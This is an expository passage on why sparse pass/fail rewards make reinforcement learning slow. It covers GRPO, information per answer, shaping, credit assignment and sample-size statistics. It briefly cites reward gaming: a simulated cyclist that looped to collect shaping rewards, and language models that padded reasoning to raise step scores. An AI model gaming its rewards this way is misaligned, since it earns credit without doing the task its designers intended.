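Real training sets contain many problems outside that range. In a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that 58.8% of 16,882 training steps produced groups of eight with identical rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. An average pass rate can hide this. If a model passes half its problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is 50%, but only 7.7% of its groups of eight contain both passes and failures.

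Some of this loss comes from GRPO's design, which discards any group in which every answer fails, although those failures contain a little information. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compared answers with a fixed reference instead of the group's average, so that when every answer in a group fails, training makes them all less likely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one rule of this kind scored 73.8% with groups of four, against 28.4% for a common variant of GRPO. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to 85.8% against 81.7%.

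### The argument over bits per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives language models very little to learn from. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it gets feedback on every token. Ord estimates that it can learn at most 16 bits from each token early on and about 3 bits for most of the training. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only one verdict per answer, which carries at most 1 bit. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so it got less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long tasks such as software projects, Ord guesses that one attempt takes a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million.

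Long attempts and low pass rates together reduce how much a model learns per token. A pass/fail verdict gives at most one bit per attempt, and at a pass rate of 1% it gives only 0.08 bits on average, even if the attempt took a million tokens. As problems get harder and the pass rate falls toward zero, the verdict provides less information, whereas the right answer would provide more because the model is less able to predict it.

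Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. He adds that scores for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment hardly matters.

The shortage of bits also makes it puzzling that reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' mathematics and programming. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth and that the shortage results in a lack of breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing programs are consistent with this, since learning one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

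Another explanation is that a verdict carries few bits, but those bits concern the goal itself. Pretraining, by contrast, teaches a model to predict every word of a text, including many that have no bearing on whether an answer is right. The model has also learned most of what it needs from pretraining, so a small change may be enough.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a change to a language model can improve its reasoning. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of a Qwen2.5 model and trained only 13 new ones, which take up 26 bytes. Training with GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. The GRPO run graded about 90,000 answers, so the grades supplied at most about 90,000 bits. That limit is far above the 208 bits that the 13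 parameters can hold.

Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation needs more model capacity than learning from rewards because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features made it right, so the model has to store the wording along with the method. Over many graded answers, the features that matter consistently correlate with the reward, and the effects of the others cancel out.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reaches a similar conclusion. It calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of DeepSeek-R1, trained on 5.3 million graded answers. At one bit each, the grades total about two-thirds of a megabyte, less than many digital photographs. In the company's experiments on mathematics, training a small add-on to a model worked as well as training all of the model's parameters.

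The two positions are compatible. The shortage of bits explains why a program that starts from nothing learns so slowly, and why a model that never solves a problem can't learn it from verdicts alone. It doesn't explain how a few hundred thousand verdicts can make a model much better at mathematics. The idea that a small, well-aimed change is enough does explain this, but it doesn't let us predict how large a change a new skill will need. The 13-number result may also be a favourable case, because Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge.

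Tests with many attempts per problem support the idea that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave five models 256 attempts at each problem in three sets of mathematics questions. After ordinary RLVR, the share of problems a model solved at least once was, on average, half a percentage point lower than before. RLVR often improves a model's first attempt, so it seems to have made known solutions more likely without adding many new ones.

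Ord also links the shortage of bits to the amount of computation that reinforcement learning needs. Using slopes read off OpenAI's published charts, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much computation in reinforcement learning, but only 100 times as much if the model instead thinks longer when it answers. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that these slopes rest on a few points from charts with missing axis labels, and that in another comparison a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If a change of algorithm can make that much difference, the number of bits per answer can't be the only thing that determines how much computation is needed.

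### Raising the pass rate

A learner can avoid most of the search by starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds. Pretraining provides one for many tasks, and demonstrations can provide one for some of the others. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed and picked 20 for a teacher to explain: ten that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it had just failed to solve in 256. After imitating these explanations, the model trained with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Three rounds of this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. The method depends on a teacher who can solve what the learner cannot, and Cai and colleagues warn that copying a teacher on a large scale can make a model forget other skills.

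A curriculum, which orders tasks from easy to hard, can do the same without a teacher. The learner can first master a combination lock with one step, then one with two, and so on, so each new lock adds only one unknown action. *TorsionNet* (2020) shows that with this curriculum, random exploration needs on the order of $AT^3$ steps for a lock of length $T$ with $A$ actions, ignoring logarithms. For a lock of length 20 with two actions, that is about 16,000 steps, compared with a million attempts at the full lock.

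Someone still has to find easier tasks that lead up to the hard one. This is simple in games, because a program can play against a copy of itself. It wins about half of its games however weak it is, so each result provides close to one bit of information, and its opponent improves as it does. Chemists looking for a new drug have no comparable series of easier tasks.

### Rewards for exploring and for making progress

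A learner can also get an extra reward, called an exploration bonus, for trying something unfamiliar. In the combination lock, this bonus gives the learner a reason to try a new action at step 12 even though it has not yet found the prize at step 20. In one standard method, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that regret then grows only polynomially with the number of steps, whereas random exploration needs exponentially many attempts.

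That proof covers problems small enough for the learner to count its visits to every state. Neural networks have to estimate novelty, and their results are less dependable. On long combination locks with random disturbances, *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) found that a standard algorithm never collected any reward. With a novelty bonus, it did so after a great many episodes. *PC-PG* (2020) used a harder version in which the first action leads to one of two locks, one with a prize of 5 at the end and the other with a prize of 2. The same kind of bonus led to the larger prize in only about half of the runs, as would be expected if the learner reached the end of one lock and never went back to try the other.

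Reward shaping is more direct and gives the learner extra reward for progress towards the goal. If the designer chooses these rewards carelessly, the learner may accumulate them without reaching the goal. In a well-known case from 1998, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target rode in a loop instead, receiving the same reward on every lap.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that rules this out, which Wiewiora (2003) sets out in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

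$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of waiting. With $\gamma = 1$, a cyclist who gains 10 points by riding towards the target loses them again by riding back, so a loop earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with these payments is also optimal without them.

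The guarantee concerns the best policy, not how long the learner takes to find it. Wiewiora proved that, for learners that estimate the value of each action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the starting estimates. Shaping is therefore a first guess at those values, and a bad guess can slow learning. If the starting values are too low, the learner may take exponentially long to reach the goal even once. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that adding the same constant to every potential can speed up learning without changing which states the designer prefers.

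Designing a useful potential also requires some knowledge of the solution. In the combination lock, a designer who could reward each correct step would already know the combination. The next section discusses rewards for single steps of reasoning in language models, which raise a similar difficulty.

### Getting more from each failure

A hockey player who shoots wide of the net has still learned how to hit a puck to that spot. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a training method. After a failed episode, the program stores the episode a second time, replacing the original goal with the state it reached, so that the same actions count as a success. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, what it learns about reaching one goal can help it reach others.

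"Hindsight Experience Replay" describes a method that learns from a failed attempt by relabelling the outcome it reached as the goal. In the paper's simplest test, a program had to flip a row of switches one at a time until they matched a target pattern. A standard algorithm could handle up to 13 switches without relabelled goals and 50 with them. Exploration bonuses don't help here, because 40 switches have about a trillion settings and almost every one is new to the program. The method also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects from pass/fail rewards alone, and it did better with those than with shaped rewards. But it works only where a failure at one goal is a success at another that the learner might be asked to reach, which isn't the case for a bridge design that collapses.

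The evaluator can also give more detailed feedback, such as a test suite's report of which test failed and on which input. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that scoring every step is no substitute, because the learner still can't tell from a low score what to change.

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes a method for improving a text, such as a computer program or the written formula of a molecule, through written comments. A language model proposes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best one so far, picks the better of the two and explains why. The model then reads all the comments to date and tries again, with no change to its parameters.

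They tested the method on designing molecules to bind to six proteins, using a score that combined simulated binding strength and resemblance to known drugs.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Best of 260,155 known molecules for each protein | 9.89 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent, told only which molecule was better | 8.17 |
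| Many independent proposals, no feedback | 8.13 |
| Feedback Descent with comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Knowing only which molecule was better barely helped, and the wrong comments were worse than none. According to Stanford AI Lab, the method also needed 3.8 times fewer binding simulations than REINVENT. In a separate test on improving a language model's instructions, the method beat GRPO by 3 to 21 percentage points on all four tasks with the same number of trials.

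Part of the advantage over REINVENT probably comes from outside knowledge. The comments included chemical measurements and comparisons with known compounds, and the model received a description of each protein, so it learned from chemists' past work as well as its own trials. The comparison with the version that received only the preferences is fairer, since both used the same language model and loop. Lee and colleagues add that the method relies on strong evaluators, which some fields may lack.

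## Credit assignment: finding the step that caused a late outcome

A learner that gets only a verdict at the end faces the problem of credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

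The difficulty of credit assignment depends on how many decisions come before the result, which may have little to do with how long the result takes. A computer can play a simulated game of chess in milliseconds, but the game includes dozens of moves, and a faster computer wouldn't make it any clearer which move won. A single injection involves only one decision, even though its effect may take years to show.

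### Returns and values

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for 0.004%. Because discounting applies per step, a robot that acts ten times a second with this discount factor looks about ten seconds ahead. A smaller $\gamma$ makes credit assignment easier, but only because the learner largely ignores late rewards, which is a mistake if they matter.

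A value function gives the average return a policy will get from each state. If a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, a chess position from which a program wins 60% of its games has a value of 0.6. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. A move that cuts the chance of winning from 60% to 45% has an advantage of −0.15.

### Learning values from whole episodes or single steps

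A learner can only walk forward through a corridor of five rooms, A to E. It gets a reward of 1 when it leaves room E, without discounting, so every room has a true value of 1. The learner's estimate for each room starts at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards a target.

Monte Carlo learning waits for the end of the episode and uses the actual return as the target. One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the next reward plus the estimated value of the next room:

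$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, 0.5 in this example, and the expression in square brackets is the TD error.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 1 episode | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-step TD, 1 episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One-step TD, 2 episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One-step TD, 5 episodes | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
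| TD with traces (λ = 0.9), 1 episode | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Monte Carlo updates the estimates for all five rooms after one episode. With one-step TD, the reward's effect moves back one room per episode, so the estimate for room A doesn't change until the fifth episode.

Monte Carlo does well here because nothing in the corridor is random. Suppose instead that a chess program plays well for 30 moves, reaches a winning position and then blunders. Monte Carlo counts the loss against all 30 good moves. One-step TD still credits the move that reached the winning position, because the program has won from similar positions before. TD updates have less variance because they don't depend on everything that happens later in the game, but they are biased while the estimates they rely on are wrong. This bias can shrink as the estimates improve, unlike the bias of a faulty check.

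Eligibility traces combine the two methods. The learner keeps a marker on every state it has visited and multiplies the marker by $\lambda$ at each step (and also by $\gamma$ if there is discounting). Each TD error then updates all the marked states in proportion to their markers. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives one-step TD, and 1 gives Monte Carlo. Values in between reduce the bias of one-step TD but add variance. With $\lambda = 0.9$, room A gets most of the benefit of the first episode, as the last row of the table shows.

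### Why long episodes make policy gradients noisy

Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, makes every action in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's whole return, so bad actions in a good episode become more likely too. These errors cancel out over enough episodes, but the number of episodes needed grows with the horizon.

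Suppose an episode has 100 steps and each adds an independent random reward with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the return is then 10. To detect the effect of the first action from the return, the learner needs about 100 times as many episodes as it would from the first reward alone.

When the only feedback is a pass or fail at the end, the variance of the return doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the learner multiplies every step's update by the same result. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) gives the total variance of the update as the number of steps times the variance of the reward. Zhang estimates that each action in a 100-turn task has a signal-to-noise ratio about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. This is only a rough guide, because a turn that alone decides the outcome still has a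 strong signal.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, removes some of the noise. For example, say a learner picks equally often between an action that returns 101 and one that returns 100. Without a baseline, its updates towards the better action are +101 or −100 (ignoring a constant factor), which average 0.5. With a baseline of 100.5, either choice gives an update of +0.5, because picking the worse action moves the learner away from an action that did worse than average. The average update is still 0.5, but the updates no longer vary.

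GRPO's group average is a baseline of this kind. It corrects for how hard the question is, but it can't separate the good steps of an answer from the bad ones, because every token gets the same weight. A critic, a learned value function, gives each state its own baseline. It can also replace the random remainder of an episode with an estimate, as TD does. Engineers commonly choose how far to rely on the critic by using generalized advantage estimation, a version of eligibility traces. Zhang notes that an accurate critic is notoriously hard to train for texts of thousands of tokens, which is part of GRPO's appeal.

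### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) removes the delay by moving the final reward to earlier steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the number of delay steps. With Monte Carlo, one delayed reward can increase the variance of the estimates for exponentially many states.

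The method first trains a recurrent neural network, which reads an episode step by step, to predict the final return after every step. It then pays each step the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

If an agent needs a key to open a treasure room, the predicted return jumps when it picks up the key, so that step gets the reward. The redistributed rewards add up to the final prediction, and a correction at the end makes the total match the actual return. Every policy therefore has the same average return as before, and the best policy stays the same even if the network predicts badly. If the redistribution is perfect, the expected future reward is zero at every step, and the learner only has to average the immediate rewards for each action.

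The network could also predict the return from the last state, in which the agent still holds the key, and would then give no credit for picking it up. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the network the differences between consecutive states. The key appears in these differences only when the agent picks it up.

One of their tests used a grid on which only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair of moves loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 points immediately. The remaining moves are random. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best possible return.

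| Method | Delay of 20 steps | Delay of 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 1,049 | 1,237 |
| Look-back advice, a form of reward shaping | 56,830 | 111,693 |
| Q(λ), TD with eligibility traces | 186,874 | – |
| SARSA(λ), TD with eligibility traces | 273,061 | 454,031 |

The best shaping variant still took 35,852 episodes at a delay of 20, even though its potentials came from RUDDER's redistribution. Shaping leaves the original reward at the end, so the delay remains.

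Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed this grid to expose the weaknesses of the other methods, and the results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to a standard policy gradient method raised the final score in 29 games and lowered it or made no real difference in the other 23. It helped most where rewards come late. In Bowling, where points arrive only at the end of a turn, the score rose from 56 to 192, and in Seaquest it rose from 1,616 to 4,770. In Hero the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068 because the network assigned rewards to irrelevant events. Neither version scored in Montezuma's Revenge, where RUDDER had no rewards to redistribute because the learner never found any.

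### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

An action can be part of a perfect episode without contributing to its outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues give an example in which the first move alone decides the outcome, so every later move is optimal but none deserves credit.

Hindsight methods detect this by asking whether the outcome makes it more likely that the learner took a particular action. In one version, the credit for action $a$ in state $s$, after a return of $Z$, is

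$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s, Z)}\right) Z$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the policy takes the action in that state and $P(a \mid s, Z)$ is how often it took the action in episodes that ended with that return. Suppose a chess program plays a knight move half the time in some position, and a win is worth 1. If the move appears in 80% of the games it won from there, its credit for a win is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375. If it appears in half of them, the credit is zero. The learner has to estimate these probabilities, which is difficult when few episodes end the same way. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the approach to language models, using what is known after an episode to refine the estimated values of single steps.

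Counterfactual methods go back to the decision, try another action and compare the results. A program can do this by reloading a saved game, and a language model can do something similar with text. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, stops at points within an answer, has the model finish it several times from there, and uses the share of correct endings as the value of that point. It needs no critic, but generating the extra endings takes a lot of computation.

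A doctor can't go back a year and try a different drug on the same patient, and records alone may not show what would have happened. Zhang proves that they can leave open even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a doctor treats half the patients because of a symptom that is never recorded, and every patient recovers. The records would be the same whether the drug saved every treated patient or would have killed every untreated one.

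### Learning from one score per episode

If an episode's return is the sum of its step rewards, a learner can recover those rewards from the totals alone. Similarly, a customer who pays $10 for two coffees and a cake, and $7 for one coffee and one cake, can work out that a coffee costs $3 and a cake $4. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) use this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. Their learner counts how often it took each action in each state, sees one noisy total per episode, and uses least squares to find the step rewards that best fit all the totals so far. It also has to vary its behaviour to separate the rewards, just as the customer has to buy coffee and cake in different proportions to work out their prices.

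With $S$ states, $A$ actions, a horizon of $H$ and $K$ episodes, a learner that sees the reward at every step can achieve regret of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Efroni and colleagues proved a bound of $SAH\sqrt{K}$ for a learner that sees only each episode's total reward but knows how its actions change the state. For ten states and four actions, this bound is about 6.3 times higher, which corresponds to about 40 times as many episodes for the same average regret. The algorithm is too slow to run on large problems. A practical version that also learns how its actions change the state has a bound about 400 times higher than with step rewards in the same example, if episodes have ten steps. These bounds are upper limits, and the paper leaves open how far better algorithms could lower them. In every case, regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode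 keeps falling.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* that an agent can learn from only a "good" or "bad" label for each episode, provided the labels follow a known type of formula. Efroni and colleagues point out, however, that a plain policy gradient can fail where exploration is hard, as in the combination lock.

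### Outcome rewards and step-by-step rewards for language models

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each step of the reasoning. Early results favoured process supervision. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people check every step of a model's solutions and trained a verifier to predict their judgments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over verifiers trained on final answers. This comparison tested how well verifiers judged finished solutions, not how well a model learns when step scores are its reward.

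Because human labels are expensive, later researchers produced labels automatically. A method called Math-Shepherd has the model continue several times from each step and labels the step correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. Automatic step scores can introduce new errors. Zhang describes work that found adding up step scores encourages a model to pad its reasoning with safe steps that contribute nothing. The method in that work, PURE, instead scores a solution by its worst remaining step.

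DeepSeek-R1 then showed in 2025 that a model can improve without step scores if it already solves some problems. Its developers used GRPO with rewards for correct final answers, and the model learned to write long chains of reasoning. Good step scores might still have helped, since the result doesn't rule that out.

A theorem published the same year addresses whether outcome supervision needs more data in principle. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner with a fixed set of $n$ recorded episodes and only their total rewards. As in Efroni and colleagues' method, the learner fits step rewards to the totals. It then uses them to predict how well a new policy would do, with an error of at most order

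$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward models under consideration and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage number $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any state more often than the policy behind the data did. For 20 steps with two actions each and one state per step, random data give a $C$ of 2. Coverage of whole episodes would be far worse, because any particular sequence of 20 actions is about a million times rarer in random data than under a policy that always follows it.

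Coverage of single steps is enough even though errors in the fitted rewards can cancel out in the total, with one step too high and another too low. Jia and colleagues show that when many episodes pass through the same state, different beginnings combine with different endings, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. They conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the horizon $H$. These factors can still be large, because the number of episodes has to grow with $H^3$ to keep the bound the same. Making episodes ten times as long may therefore require a thousand times as many of them.

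The theorem is of limited use for understanding language models. If each token is an action, the state is the whole text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of steps then becomes essentially coverage of whole episodes. The step rewards in the theorem are also parts of the total reward. If a task rewards only a correct final answer, every step reward before the last is zero, and adding them to the data gives the learner no new information. Lightman's labellers instead provided their own judgment of whether each step was sound.

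Jia and colleagues' second result is closer to that case. They prove that using the advantage function of any policy as a step reward doesn't change which policy is best, whereas using the value of an action can lead to a worse policy. With values, the learner can be rewarded repeatedly for being in a good position, rather than only for choices that are better than the policy's average, as with advantages.

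The theorem also assumes that the data already exist. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the learner has to explore to collect its data. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features $d$ if the learner sees only outcomes, but roughly as $d^2$ if it sees the reward at each step. They also give an algorithm that needs only outcomes and avoids this exponential growth when a small set of situations covers everything that the possible policies can reach.

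### Long agent tasks

Credit assignment is even harder when a language model works as an agent. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model repeatedly thinks, calls a tool and reads the result until it gives an answer, which earns a reward of 0 or 1. According to Zhang, such tasks take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup for fixing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang counts 56 new methods of credit assignment for language models between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents.

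Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress during a search task by how predictable the right answer has become. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything found so far, and the program computes how probable the known answer is as a continuation. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability per token of that answer after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The next call then earns

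$$\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap from 2 to 1 gives a reward of 0.69, a useless page gives 0, and a misleading page that doubles the gap gives -0.69. As with RUDDER, the total reward depends only on the start and the end, so the agent can't raise it by adding pointless searches. A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the pages it found, so each call also gets a share of the reward for progress over the next two calls. Training combines these rewards with the usual GRPO reward for a correct final answer.

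The table gives average scores on four sets of difficult search questions for models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| Training | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| TRACE | 34.0 | 38.1 |

Tao and colleagues used the same data, tools and final reward for both kinds of training, so the difference in results probably comes from crediting individual tool calls. But outcome rewards alone produced about three-quarters of the total gain, even though an episode could include 60 tool calls. Zhang cites earlier experiments in which agents trained on outcomes alone failed to learn or started repeating themselves, so this success may depend on the model and the task.

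The amount of step credit also has to be right. On one of the four sets, the smaller model scored 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE at its best settings. The score fell to 31.1 when Tao and colleagues gave the step rewards too much weight, and to 28.9 when they spread credit over too many later calls. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes the two kinds of credit, because a score for the whole episode is coarse and comparisons between single steps are noisy. It sets the mixture for each decision according to how improbable the model's response was. On simulated household tasks and online shopping, this gave the highest average success rates among the methods compared, with almost no extra computation.

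TRACE needs a short answer that the trainers already know. A request to write a market analysis or design a program has many acceptable results, so the probability of one particular text would be a poor measure of progress.

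## Noise: how random outcomes multiply the trials needed

Even when a trial involves a single decision and the result arrives at once, luck can hide whether the decision was good. A poker player can bet correctly and lose, and a patient can recover after taking a useless drug. The number of trials needed to tell which of two policies is better is proportional to the variance of the results divided by the square of the difference between the policies' average results, so halving that difference quadruples the number of trials.

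### The sample-size rule

Suppose a learner tries policy A on $n$ people and policy B on another $n$, and results within each group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each group's average has a random error, called the standard error, of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

The learner needs a threshold that luck alone rarely reaches. By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if luck would produce one that large, in either direction, at most 5% of the time. That puts the threshold at 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference $\delta$ were exactly at the threshold, the measured difference would fall short half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Setting $\delta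 = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \text{ per group}$$

| Difference to detect | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 64 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 |
| 0.01 standard deviations | 160,000 |
| A fall in mortality from 10% to 9% | 13,500 |

The last row of the table uses the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, which is $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 at 10% and about 0.082 at 9%. It also uses the multiplier 15.7 instead of the rounded 16. Testing a drug that saves one patient in a hundred therefore takes about 27,000 patients.

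The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so a difference half as large takes four times as many trials. A field's first big improvements are therefore much easier to confirm than its later refinements. If the learner compares a single average with a known figure, there is no second group to add noise, and about $8\sigma^2/\delta^2$ trials are enough, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and $\delta$ is the difference. Random verifier errors and disagreement between human judges add to the noise in the outcome itself.

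### Advertising

Online advertising has several features that help learning. Sales are objective, results arrive within weeks, and a campaign can reach millions of people. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. Each experiment compared people assigned to see a campaign with a control group. The retailers' experiments counted purchases in shops as well as online.

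The standard deviation of sales per person was typically about ten times the mean, because most people bought nothing during a campaign and a few spent a lot. In a typical retail campaign, the advertisements cost $0.14 per person, and sales averaged $7 with a standard deviation of $75. If half of each sale is profit, a return of 25% on the advertising requires $0.35 of extra sales per person. By the rule above, showing that such a campaign had any effect requires about 735,000 people per group.

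A company deciding whether to advertise needs to know whether the ads are profitable. A 10% return differs from breaking even by only 2.8 cents of sales per person, and detecting that difference takes about 115 million people per group. Detecting a 5% return takes about 460 million per group, more than the population of the United States.

Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To detect a 10% return, the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people, and the median experiment at a financial firm 1,241 times as many, because a customer there either opens a valuable account or brings in nothing. Lewis and Rao also found that similar companies in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if none of them could learn the right amount from experience.

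A company can get more data by comparing everyone who saw an advertisement with everyone who didn't, but this reduces noise at the risk of adding bias. Suppose an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each sale brings $30 in profit, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the company shows it to people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't see it, the bias is 600 times as large as the effect needed to break even.

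### Rare outcomes

Feedback is also very noisy when the outcome that matters is rare. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At a rate of $\lambda$ deaths per mile, the chance of covering $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. A fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

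| Miles needed to show that the cars are | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than people, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the same rule as before. The variance of a rare event is roughly equal to its rate, so an event that is 70 times rarer takes 70 times as many miles to measure with the same relative precision, which makes safer cars harder to evaluate.

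Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they had about 183 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

Waymo's total of 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't settle the question they asked, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 5% chance of none, so even a record with no deaths would only just support a claim about deaths alone.

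The evidence on injuries is far stronger, because injuries are more common and the difference is much larger than 20%. If the true reduction is 82%, about two million miles would usually be enough to detect it. A separate study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

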